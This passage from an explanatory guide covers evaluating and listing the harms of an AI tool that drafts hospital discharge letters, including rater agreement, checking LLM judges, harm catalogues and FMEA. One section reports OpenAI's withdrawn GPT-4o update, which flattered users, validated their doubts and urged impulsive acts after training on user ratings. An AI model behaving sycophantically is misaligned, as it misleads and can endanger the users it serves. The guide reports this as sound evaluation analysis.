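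The scheme also covers the letter that is accurate but useless to the patient. A 2018 draft list of error types from the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* at W3C, the web standards body, includes text too complex for its intended readers (a problem of "end-user suitability") and instructions that leave out a step. Both would be errors even if every sentence matched the source.

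### Agreement between reviewers, and drift over time

A severity score means little if another reviewer would have given a different one. The QA team therefore has at least two people rate the same letters without conferring. The share of letters on which they agree is easy to calculate but flattering when most letters are fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

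κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors sort 100 letters into safe and unsafe. Each calls ten unsafe, but they pick the same letter only five times. (The figures are invented.) They agree on 90 letters, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked ten letters at random, they would have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 letters that at least one doctor thought unsafe, they agreed on a third.

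Severity levels have an order, and mistaking minor for critical is worse than mistaking minor for major. Weighted kappa accounts for this by penalising larger disagreements more. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when most of the variation comes from differences between items rather than between ratings of the same item.

People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was a moderate 0.59, and one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to clearly exceed the noise. Weighted kappa was 0.63 for whether an idea was acceptable, but only 0.28 for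 whether it was clear. The hospital's reviewers should be more consistent on medicines, because checking whether a letter mentions a tablet is easier than judging a research idea. The result for clarity is more worrying, and is another reason to ask patients what they understood instead of having doctors guess.

When reviewers disagree, they should go through the disputed letters together, fix the wording that caused the disagreement, and rate a new batch. Someone also needs the authority to decide the remaining cases and record why. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports seven reviewers' scores against a gold standard before and after such a calibration round. Six improved by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, ending between 76% and 83%. The seventh fell to 69%, and the researchers left that reviewer out of the final panel.

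It makes sense to drop a careless reviewer, but reviewers can agree with a gold standard that is wrong. If the hospital's outlier is the family doctor, who repeatedly rates as critical the errors that the ward doctors call minor, dropping that doctor may remove the only panel member who sees what happens after discharge. Lommel and colleagues argue that some disagreement comes from language itself, and that trained linguists who differ over single sentences tend to converge on larger samples. They say a stable score needs a sample of more than 3,400 words, so the hospital should score letters in batches and give little weight to the score for a single letter.

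Standards also change while people apply them, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls criteria drift. The nine practitioners were checking a model that picked out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns.

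Adding a criterion usually means that the reviewer has learnt something. People can't list every way a letter might go wrong before they have read some. The study calls this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but only find their criteria by grading. Loosening a criterion because the model keeps breaking it is more dangerous. A pharmacist who has read 200 drafts with vague follow-up dates may stop marking them as errors, and the recorded error rate will then fall even though the letters haven't improved.

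The QA team can make drift visible, though it can't prevent it, by numbering the versions of the rubric, re-grading earlier letters when a definition changes, and including a few old letters in each new batch. Zhang and colleagues used a repeated item in this way. They had tuned an AI system to the researchers' first ratings, and its new ideas seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. The average change in that rating was too small to distinguish from chance, so the study is better evidence that judgement is unsteady than that raters grow steadily more lenient.

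The release threshold most needs to be fixed before testing, because a team that sets it after seeing the results will be tempted to choose a level the tool already meets. A testing framework for UK government departments, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has teams write down their targets, such as the maximum acceptable error rate, at the planning stage.

### Checking a model judge against people

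Reviewers have to read many letters to check whether critical errors are below a threshold. If they check 300 random letters and find no critical error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 dangerous letters in a month when 10,000 are sent. A standard approximation for this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number checked. To rule out more than ten dangerous letters a month, the reviewers would have to read 3,000 without finding a critical error.

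Many teams therefore have another language model apply the rubric. To check this judge, people grade a sample of outputs themselves, then calculate what share of the bad outputs the judge catches and what share of the good ones it wrongly fails. *Who Validates the Validators?* measured both for automatic checks, some written in ordinary code and some using a model. On 84 outputs from a medical application, the checks selected by the paper's tool, EvalGen, caught a third of the 27 bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones. On 100 product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. Today's models would probably do better, but a hospital should still ask for both figures.

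A judge can have high overall agreement with doctors and still miss most critical errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors find critical errors in 20 of 300 letters, and the judge catches 8 of the 20 and wrongly fails 3 good letters. It agrees with the doctors on 285 letters, or 95%, but misses 12 of the 20 with critical errors. A judge that passed every letter would reach 93%. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) notes more generally that judges with similar overall agreement may differ in how severe they are, how they use the scale and which criteria they respond to.

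Adding more model judges doesn't guarantee reliable scores. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that models that grade each other can become consistent among themselves while moving away from human judgement, for instance by all preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. It recommends comparing judges with people or with results on the actual task, and testing whether the order or style of the answers affects the scores. The wording of the rubric also affects the scores models give, as it does with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found no model that was acceptably consistent on every criterion, but more detailed instructions made the scores considerably more consistent.

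Even the same model judge can give a different verdict when it is run again. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had recent models review about 24 scientific papers twice. Two GPT models kept all their ratings, while the others moved between one and five papers across the acceptance threshold. Replacing the judge with a newer version can distort the results more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the change in scoring.

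Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test calls on items of known quality before trusting a new version of the judge. If all the scores have shifted but the items are still ranked in the same order, the team can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the team has to score everything again, and if the scores no longer separate good items from bad, it shouldn't use the judge. The procedure requires few calls, but Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing some of their data and have tested them on only two further pairs of models.

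The hospital can avoid some of these problems by using the model judge for fewer tasks. Checking the medicine list against the pharmacy record, for instance, needs only ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. Nahar and colleagues found Microsoft teams using model judges even to check whether generated code had valid syntax, which a conventional program does better. Where the hospital does need a model, it could use the model to mark errors and leave the scoring to people. In translate5, a translation program, the AI reports each error with a confidence level, and weights set in a configuration file turn the errors into a score.

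### What teams do now

Few teams work this systematically. Nahar and colleagues followed 26 interviews with a survey at Microsoft. They emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of them about work on language models. Of those who answered, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation and 50.6% had used models to judge outputs, but only 33.8% had adopted clear rubrics and scoring. About two thirds agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable. Some interviewees called the model judges "flaky" and had people check their verdicts. The percentages are rough, because the survey covered one company in 2024 and had a response rate below 3%. If they are close to correct, some teams were asking a model to apply a standard they had never written down.

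Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to large corporations, and identified ten practices. Four are ways of evaluating: informal checks, user feedback, expert review and automated tests. Three concern design: working out criteria, choosing metrics and building reusable tools. Three are organisational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are measuring, documenting it, and arguing for the time and money. Seventeen interviewees used feedback from users, but only six described documenting and sharing their methods.

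Seventeen interviewees also had trouble turning results into improvements, which the paper calls the results-actionability gap. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising. The team took this seriously but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation. Another interviewee said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to a team that doesn't know what caused it. The fault could lie in the instructions, the model, the documents it retrieved or a combination.

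Marking individual errors, such as "medicine change missing", gives the supplier more useful information than a low score does. It still doesn't identify the cause, since the model may have dropped the change or may never have received it because the medicine list was a day old. The hospital can tell which happened only if it keeps the input with each draft. It should also agree in advance how to respond to each result. For example, one critical error in the weekly sample could mean that the ward stops using the tool until someone has explained the error.

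### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had automated evaluations, expert testers and trials with real users, but in April 2025 it still released an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

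The automated evaluations had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

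OpenAI had some reason to launch. The testers felt uneasy but hadn't identified the problem, and a company that held back every update that made someone uneasy would release very few. But the favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, so good evaluation results were no evidence against it. The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings as a new signal in training the update. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, whether or not it has become more useful.

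OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the launch process didn't measure sycophancy, and no rule allowed this kind of bad behaviour to stop a release. Only the testers were in a position to notice the problem. Their unease should have delayed the launch until someone had read enough conversations to say what was wrong, though it shouldn't have been an automatic veto. Two days of monitoring after the release were enough to show the problem.

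Willison (2025), writing on a personal blog, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. OpenAI largely agreed, and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Still, this is one case, reported by the company, and people know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, so nobody can say how reliable a warning their unease is.

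### Informal judgement, and who should decide

Teams call this informal testing a "vibe check", and 12 of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees started with one. The researchers consider it a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a bad habit that better metrics will replace. An experienced person can notice faults that no rubric covers because nobody has named them yet. Teams also develop rubrics from informal judgement. One interviewee kept asking what had made an answer seem bad, and turned the reasons into criteria. Another, who was building a writing assistant, read lines aloud to hear whether they sounded like the character, and recorded marks out of ten in a spreadsheet.

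Informal checks reflect only the reactions of the people doing them. The chatbot that struck one user as patronising had seemed fine to its developers, and more testing among themselves would not have revealed the problem. Such checks are also hard to repeat after an update and easy to overrule when a launch date is close. The argument that they are irreplaceable rests on interviews with practitioners, and the study didn't compare teams to see whether those that relied on informal checks found more faults. The sensible course is to use informal judgement to find problems and a rubric to count them, and to require a written answer whenever an experienced tester objects.

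The organization must also decide who sets the standard and who can stop a release. Product staff know the tool and can fix it, but they are also under pressure to meet the deadline. Domain experts can tell which omissions are dangerous, though a hospital doctor may not know what a family practice does with the letter. Independent QA staff have less reason to lower the standard, but without expert help they may measure whatever is easy to count. Affected users know things that none of the others do, but their approval alone is a poor guide. Some people enjoyed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and patients can't tell from a letter that it has left out a medicine change.

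In the translation-industry procedure that *Preliminary Stage* describes, the client and the project manager negotiate the specifications, the project manager chooses error types, weights and a pass mark to fit them, and a professional linguist marks the errors. The UK government framework gives the decision to release to senior owners and governance boards, who are supposed to base it on the evidence. It also provides for outside assessors where appropriate.

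The hospital could combine these. Pharmacists, family doctors and patients would decide what counts as an error and how severe it is. A QA team would measure the errors and could halt a release. It would report to the medical director, not to the manager responsible for introducing the tool. The manager could appeal but couldn't change the threshold. This would be slower than letting the product team decide, but the delay is worth it when a missed line can make a patient bleed. It would be excessive for a tool that only corrected spelling.

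## List the possible harms and the people they could reach

Assessors draw up a list of possible harms because a rubric can't detect some of them, such as the wrong person opening a letter or family practices receiving more letters than they can read. People are unlikely to look for a harm that isn't on the list.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) point out in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that people who start with a blank page tend to write down familiar risks such as privacy and security. Such a list would fit almost any product, so the hospital learns little from it about this one. Drawing on the team's own experience makes the list more specific, but limits it to what the team has seen or can imagine. Published catalogues, records of past incidents and people who know the setting each fill some of the gaps.

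### Published catalogues

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms found in them into five types, with 20 sub-types.

| Type of harm | What it covers | A candidate for the discharge tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that stereotype, demean or erase a social group, or deny people the chance to say who they are | Drafts describe patients with an addiction as "drug-seeking", and family doctors take their pain less seriously |
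| Allocative | Loss of opportunities, services or money | A draft leaves out a referral, and the patient never gets physiotherapy at home |
| Quality of service | A system that works worse for some groups and costs them extra effort | Letters are less complete for patients who spoke through an interpreter, and they have to phone the ward |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence that technology makes easier, damage to health and well-being, and loss of privacy | A violent partner opens the letter and reads what the patient told a nurse |
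| Societal | Damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Invented diagnoses enter the records that medical researchers use |

The catalogue is most useful for harms that a quality review would miss. The letter that the violent partner opens, for example, could be complete, accurate and easy to read. But the number of headings that cover a kind of harm is a poor guide to how much it matters in a hospital. The patient who bleeds falls under "diminished health and well-being", one of 20 sub-types. Shelby and colleagues also warn that a taxonomy can narrow people's imagination by drawing attention away from whatever it leaves out. Their taxonomy is based mainly on academic work with a Eurocentric outlook, and it omits much of what community campaigners have written.

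A catalogue entry suggests a possible harm, but someone still has to connect it to the setting. For example, Shelby and colleagues cite a study in which speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If the hospital's doctors dictate their notes, the team should ask whether the software makes more mistakes with some doctors' speech than with others'. The people harmed would then be those doctors' patients, who don't use the software themselves.

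Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, start from the product instead of the person. They argue that debates about AI ethics often take for granted that a system works. From a public repository of more than 800 cases, they selected 283 in which a failure of the technology had led to the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible with the data available. A draft can't explain why a doctor stopped a tablet if nobody recorded the reason, though a model may supply a plausible one.
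- Engineering failures include poor design, careless implementation and missing safeguards. Idaho built a formula for disability benefits after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. A junior doctor might feel the same about a draft.
- Some failures appear only after deployment. Google's search engine once answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. In a discharge letter, "do not restart" could become "restart".
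- Communication failures happen when buyers misunderstand what a product can do. Amazon promoted its facial recognition to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said after criticism that police should use 95% or 99%. A hospital whose patients stay for weeks could similarly rely on accuracy figures from short, routine stays.

Many of these cases involve much weaker models than today's, and a current model would rarely drop the "not". Better models help less with the other groups because they still can't report what nobody wrote down. Raji and colleagues give the hospital a list of ways the tool could fail, but not a list of the people those failures would harm, so the team also needs a catalogue of harms.

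For each line of both catalogues, the team can write down a candidate harm or a reason the line doesn't apply. Details of the setting help make the candidates specific. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) suggests asking how many people a system affects, whether any of them belong to protected groups, and whether they can opt out. Patients can't opt out of the discharge tool if nobody tells them about it. They also have less reason to query a strange instruction if they think a doctor wrote it.

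Some catalogues also supply questions to ask. *List of Harms*, a web page adapted from a Microsoft framework, includes the question of how a technology might reduce people's ability to use manual controls. For the hospital, the question is whether junior doctors who have spent two years editing drafts could write a safe summary on their own when the tool is down.

### Records of past incidents

Incident records show how particular harms came about, sometimes through combinations that no catalogue lists. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded the kind of output, who was harmed, how, and which failure modes contributed. They practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled disagreements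 by discussion. When a report didn't say whether anyone was harmed, they assumed someone was.

They identified 41 kinds of harm and 14 failure modes, and an incident could have several failure modes. Problems with how people used the system were the most common (301), followed by problems in development and evaluation (118), design (112) and release (9). Malicious use alone accounted for 198, many of them deepfakes, and hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact, accounted for 56.

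Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to interact with the system. Several magazines, for example, had to close their online submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming their editors. But an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. The earlier study's use of a language model to classify incidents may also explain some of it.

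Like the magazine editors, the discharge tool's patients receive outputs from a tool they don't use. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented, which took both a hallucination and a lawyer who didn't check. A doctor could sign a letter with an invented diagnosis in the same way. A less obvious harm, similar to the one at the magazines, is that the hospital may send more and longer letters if the tool makes them quick to produce, and a family practice may miss an urgent request among them.

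Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and assigned each a single primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm.

| Family of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
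| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest family includes Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to putting such a chatbot in an app with many young users, not to a defect in the model. The study supports looking beyond the model when listing harms, but it doesn't show that 59% of the harm AI does to children comes from deployment.

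One reason is that calculating a rate requires knowing how often people used these systems without incident, and nobody knows that. Reporting is also uneven. Journalists cover sudden and shocking events more readily than slow ones, companies have little incentive to publicise problems they find themselves, and employees who use AI without permission tend to hide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the press reports one in ten deepfake frauds but only one in 5,000 harmful errors in hospital letters. A database containing 50 frauds and two harmful letters would represent 500 frauds and 10,000 harmful letters.

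The choice of database also matters. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor because it is compiled automatically and defines incidents more broadly, but Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from it.

Coders also disagree about how to classify incidents. Jiao and colleagues checked this on 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 only tentative ones, so the researchers call their findings on failure modes provisional. Kappa was 0.58 for whether to flag an incident as a worst case. Disagreement can arise because categories overlap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared a language model's labels with people's labels, and either label was defensible in many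 of the mismatches.

The family totals may be more reliable than the counts within each family, because the pairs that coders found hardest to tell apart each fall within one family. These pairs were breaches of social norms and breaches of rules, and improper use and malicious use. But allowing only one failure mode per incident hides combinations. For example, Jiao and colleagues classify a school gun detector's mistaking a bag of chips for a weapon as a model failure, although they blame the incident's severity on the armed response.

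The hospital should therefore use incidents to find harms, not to rank them. Its own records may be more useful than any public database, because complaints and near-miss reports describe its own wards. Records about letters that doctors wrote without AI are worth including, since many of the same things can go wrong after a letter is written. People also use online forums to describe problems too small for the news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of harms from Reddit comments, but warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Such comments are unlikely to come from patients like an 85-year-old on fifteen medicines.

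### People who know the setting

The team draws a stakeholder map, a list of everyone who could affect the system or be affected by it. The map helps the team find the right people to ask about details missing from catalogues and databases, such as what a care-home worker does with a discharge letter. A good first draft separates stakeholders who interact with the system from those who don't, as Li and colleagues do. The hospital, its doctors and the supplier interact with the discharge tool, while patients, relatives, family doctors and organisations such as pharmacies and care homes don't. The map should also include communities, such as patients who read little English, and the wider public, whose future treatment may depend on research using these records.

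The team can extend the map by asking each person on it who else should be included. Zhou and colleagues automate this with a language model that plays each stakeholder in turn, merges duplicates, and stops when a round adds nobody new or when it reaches a limit. The same method works with real people. The family doctor might mention the clerk who updates prescriptions, the clerk might mention the pharmacist who packs weekly pill boxes, and the pharmacist might mention the care-home worker who hands out the tablets.

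Interviewers will learn more by asking what happened to the last confusing letter than by asking about the risks of AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a survey of 960 people in the United States. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot. Half described only how someone was using it, and the rest also described what went wrong.

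Before reading a scenario, participants who mentioned negative effects of generative AI mostly named broad ones, such as job losses and environmental damage. After reading one, participants named a much wider range of harms, including physical injury and financial loss. The harms they named depended more on the details of the use than on the type of failure. For example, two scenarios illustrated a failure of common sense, but people named false beliefs when a chatbot couldn't name an African country beginning with K, and injury when one put nuts in a nut-free recipe. People named similar harms whether or not the scenario told them what had gone wrong.

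When participants had to say what could go wrong, 28% mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned hallucination. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. This may be partly because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and people may not readily imagine themselves as the culprit. The sample was also unusual, since 93% already used generative AI. Still, the results suggest that the hospital shouldn't rely on patients to think of a medicine list that is a day out of date. The supplier and the hospital's IT staff are better placed to raise that risk, while patients can describe what they would do with the letter.

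The team can write its own scenarios for interviews. An invented example might read: "You come home on Friday evening. The letter says to stop one of your tablets, but your pill box for the week is already packed. What do you do?" A patient might answer that they would take everything in the box until Monday because the pharmacy is closed. Continuing to take the stopped tablet is a new candidate harm, even though the letter was correct.

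Workshops help when a harm depends on how several people react to each other. In open discussion, people forget ideas while waiting to speak or keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tried two methods with more structure in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In Empathy Mapping, a team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Each team did this for one person they could relate to and one they couldn't. In a Futures Wheel, a team puts the AI system in the centre of the page, assumes its use has become normal, and asks what happens next. Effects that everyone finds plausible go in the first ring, their consequences in the second, and the consequences of those in the third.

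For the discharge tool, the first ring might be that letters look tidier and more complete. In the second ring, family practices therefore phone the ward less often with questions. In the third, the ward stops hearing about its mistakes, because it used to learn of them from those calls. No single bad letter would reveal this harm, and a reviewer at the hospital would see only that the complaints had stopped.

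Good participation takes time, and many organisations struggle to assemble a representative group. If the hospital can manage only a few conversations, it should start with the people furthest from the project, because their knowledge is hardest to get any other way. It should also talk to patients without their doctors present, since patients may not want to criticise the ward where they are being treated.

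### Language models that suggest harms

A language model can list harms in a minute, but the list is often generic. Zhou and colleagues tried to improve on this by having a model play many stakeholders who pass ideas to each other. Their tool then favours ideas from roles that connect otherwise separate groups, as the clerk connects the hospital with the pharmacy. In a test on a companion chatbot, the risks the tool produced scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and 0.5 points higher than those from other set-ups with several simulated participants. They were no less plausible or severe.

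The researchers then gave lists of risks to 11 teams of young chatbot users from non-Western countries as starting points for a Futures Wheel. Some lists came from the tool and others from 45 AI practitioners. The teams with the tool's list found more risks overall, particularly ones that affect society or arise from how people interact with the chatbot. But every team started with a list, so the comparison can't show whether a list is better than none. Finding more risks also doesn't mean finding more of the harms that would actually occur.

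AI seems to help less with assessing specialised uses. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI assistance and some without. For a companion chatbot, the AI improved both the quality of the assessments and people's experience of the workshop. For software that allocates donor kidneys, it improved quality very little. Participants used the AI less to come up with ideas than to group them and work out responses later. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI do the tedious work and offer hints only when a group is stuck.

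A discharge tool is closer to kidney allocation than to a companion chatbot, so the hospital should expect modest help from a model in listing harms. Newer models have more medical knowledge than the ones in the workshops, but no model will have information about the clerk who updates prescriptions unless someone supplies it, so the prompt should include the written description of the system in use.

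Another approach is to have the software search for evidence. *LITMUS* (2026) breaks a use of AI into small tasks, pairs each task with risks from a taxonomy, and searches the scientific literature for passages that support or contradict each pairing. This makes its suggestions easy to trace. In one check, its judgements matched the majority of three human reviewers in 49 out of 50 cases. It works less well for risks that few researchers have written about. A hospital could use it to check for well-known harms it had missed, but finding nothing wouldn't show that a harm is unlikely.

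It seems best for people to make their own list first and then ask a model what they have missed. This keeps the model's familiar suggestions from determining which harms people consider, and it shows how many entries the model added. Someone who knows the setting should check each suggestion before it goes on the list.

### Writing the entries and deciding when to stop

Each entry should say who could be harmed, what the harm would be, and which use of which output could lead to it. An entry such as "The tool may be biased" is too vague to trace or test. A specific entry gives the end of the chain from attribute to harm, so later steps can work back from it. The entries below are invented.

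| Who | What harm | Through which use of which output | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a violent partner | The partner attacks the patient | The hospital posts a letter that repeats what the patient told a nurse, and the partner opens it | Catalogue of harms |
| A care-home resident | A fall after a double dose of a sedative | A care worker follows a letter that lists the same drug under two names | Interview with a pharmacist |
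| A patient who needs an urgent blood test | Kidney damage that the test would have caught | Practice staff miss the request among many long letters | Incident at a magazine |
| A patient who goes home during an outage | A missed follow-up appointment | No draft is available, and a junior doctor who has never written a summary leaves it out | *List of Harms* |

The last entry belongs on the list even though it involves no output. The team should keep entries that seem unlikely, since estimating likelihood is a separate step that needs evidence. It can merge entries that describe the same harm to the same people by the same route, but it should keep them separate if the routes differ, because a safeguard against one route may not work against the other.

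No team can list every possible harm, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Shelby and colleagues stopped looking for new papers when the ones they were reading no longer produced new themes, which researchers call saturation. The hospital can use the same rule, but it has to vary whom it asks, because one group can run out of new harms to suggest while others still have some to add. For example, using invented figures, interviews with four ward doctors might produce eleven, five, one and no new entries, and the next interview, with a care-home worker, might produce six.

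A workable rule is to stop when the team has gone through every line of the chosen catalogues, spoken to at least one person from each group on the stakeholder map, and held three conversations in a row, with people from different groups, that added no new entry. A reworded entry doesn't count as new. The team should also set a deadline and, if it runs out of time, record which groups it didn't reach. It should reopen the list when the supplier changes the model, when a new kind of ward starts using the tool, or when a complaint describes a harm that isn't on the list.

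## Trace model errors to their consequences

Once assessors have listed the possible harms, they work out which errors could lead to each one and what else would have to go wrong. Three engineering techniques help. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that fails and traces the effects. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a part should do and uses a fixed list of words to find ways it could do something else. Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works back to its causes.

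### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is a method for working out what happens if a part fails. It dates back to a 1949 US military manual on equipment failures. According to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration*, NASA adopted it for missions such as Apollo, and the car industry took it up after problems with the Ford Pinto.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, later adapted FMEA to healthcare. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes five stages. The organisation chooses a topic, then assembles a team that includes people who know the process and people who don't. The team draws the process as a numbered series of steps, then lists how each step could fail and why. For example, staff confirming a patient's drug allergies might record none of them or only some.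 Finally, the team decides what to change and how to measure the result.

The scope has to be narrow. DeRosier and colleagues divide hospital discharge into seven steps, then divide the first, getting medical equipment into the patient's home, into seven more. They consider that first step enough for a whole analysis. For the discharge tool, a first table could cover only the drafting and signing of the letter.

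"The model gives a wrong answer" is too vague to be a useful failure mode. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, uses the example of software that suggests email replies. A suggestion might be off topic, incomprehensible, offensive or slow, each with different consequences and remedies. The same approach gives four rows for the discharge tool (all details invented).

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Immediate effect | Effect on the family doctor and patient | Existing check |
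|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted medicine change | The model leaves it out, or a doctor stopped the medicine after the nightly copy of the list | The draft doesn't mention that the hospital stopped the blood thinner | The practice renews the prescription and the patient bleeds | The signing doctor, who may not have treated the patient |
| Invented diagnosis | The notes say "exclude epilepsy" and the model reports epilepsy | The draft lists a disease the patient doesn't have | The family doctor adds it to the record and tells the patient not to drive | The signing doctor |
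| Wrong patient's data | Someone typed a note into the wrong record | The draft reports another patient's kidney results | The family doctor changes a dose that was right, and the other patient loses privacy | The signing doctor, if the results look odd |
| Unclear instruction | The model copies a phrase from the notes | The draft says "withhold anticoagulation pending renal review" | The family doctor understands it, but the patient keeps taking the tablets | None |

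The last column shows that catching three of the failure modes depends on the same doctor, who has about four minutes per letter. The fourth has no check, because a doctor who understands the phrase has no reason to change it.

DeRosier and colleagues have teams ask three questions about each serious failure mode: whether the whole process would fail if this part did, whether an effective control already exists, and whether the failure is obvious enough for someone to notice in time. The omission does badly on the last question. An invented diagnosis is at least on the page, whereas the doctor has to remember a missing change. (Many teams also give each row a numerical score, which belongs to the later step of rating risks.)

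Even a long table of failure modes can have serious gaps. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automatically outlines the relevant structures on patients' scans and plans their radiotherapy. In an earlier failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), experts found 290 possible failure modes, 126 of which existed only because of the automation. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) report that team members then used four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates, and after the team removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 79 remained that the previous analyses had missed.

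The three new failure modes that the experts rated as most serious all concerned people. Staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the system had done it, each might leave the responsibility to someone else without saying so, or nobody might have the job of checking the outlines. Two groups of users in South Africa said their own procedures made this unlikely, but agreed that staff could grow complacent if they believed the software had "already checked everything". Nair and colleagues didn't have a second team repeat the search without language models, so any second round might have found some of the 79. Still, a team is more likely to find failures like these if it treats the steps people carry out as parts that can fail.

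FMEA also examines one failure at a time, so it tends to miss harms caused by several small failures together. Because it starts from failures, it can also miss harms that occur when every part works as designed. STPA is meant to find these harms.

### HAZOP and its guide words

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1960s to examine plant designs pipe by pipe, using prompts such as "no flow" and "more pressure". The current international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), also applies it to procedures, including emergency planning and the use of horns in a train yard.

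The team looks for ways the system could depart from what its designers intended. It picks one element of the system, writes down what that element is meant to do, and combines it with each guide word in turn, dropping the combinations that make no sense. For each remaining combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and what safeguards exist.

For the discharge letter, the intent might be for the patient and their current family doctor to each receive one correct letter on the day of discharge. Applying four guide words to this intent gives the following deviations, which are also invented.

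| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The doctor never signs the draft, so no letter goes out | The practice doesn't know about the hospital stay and renews the old prescriptions |
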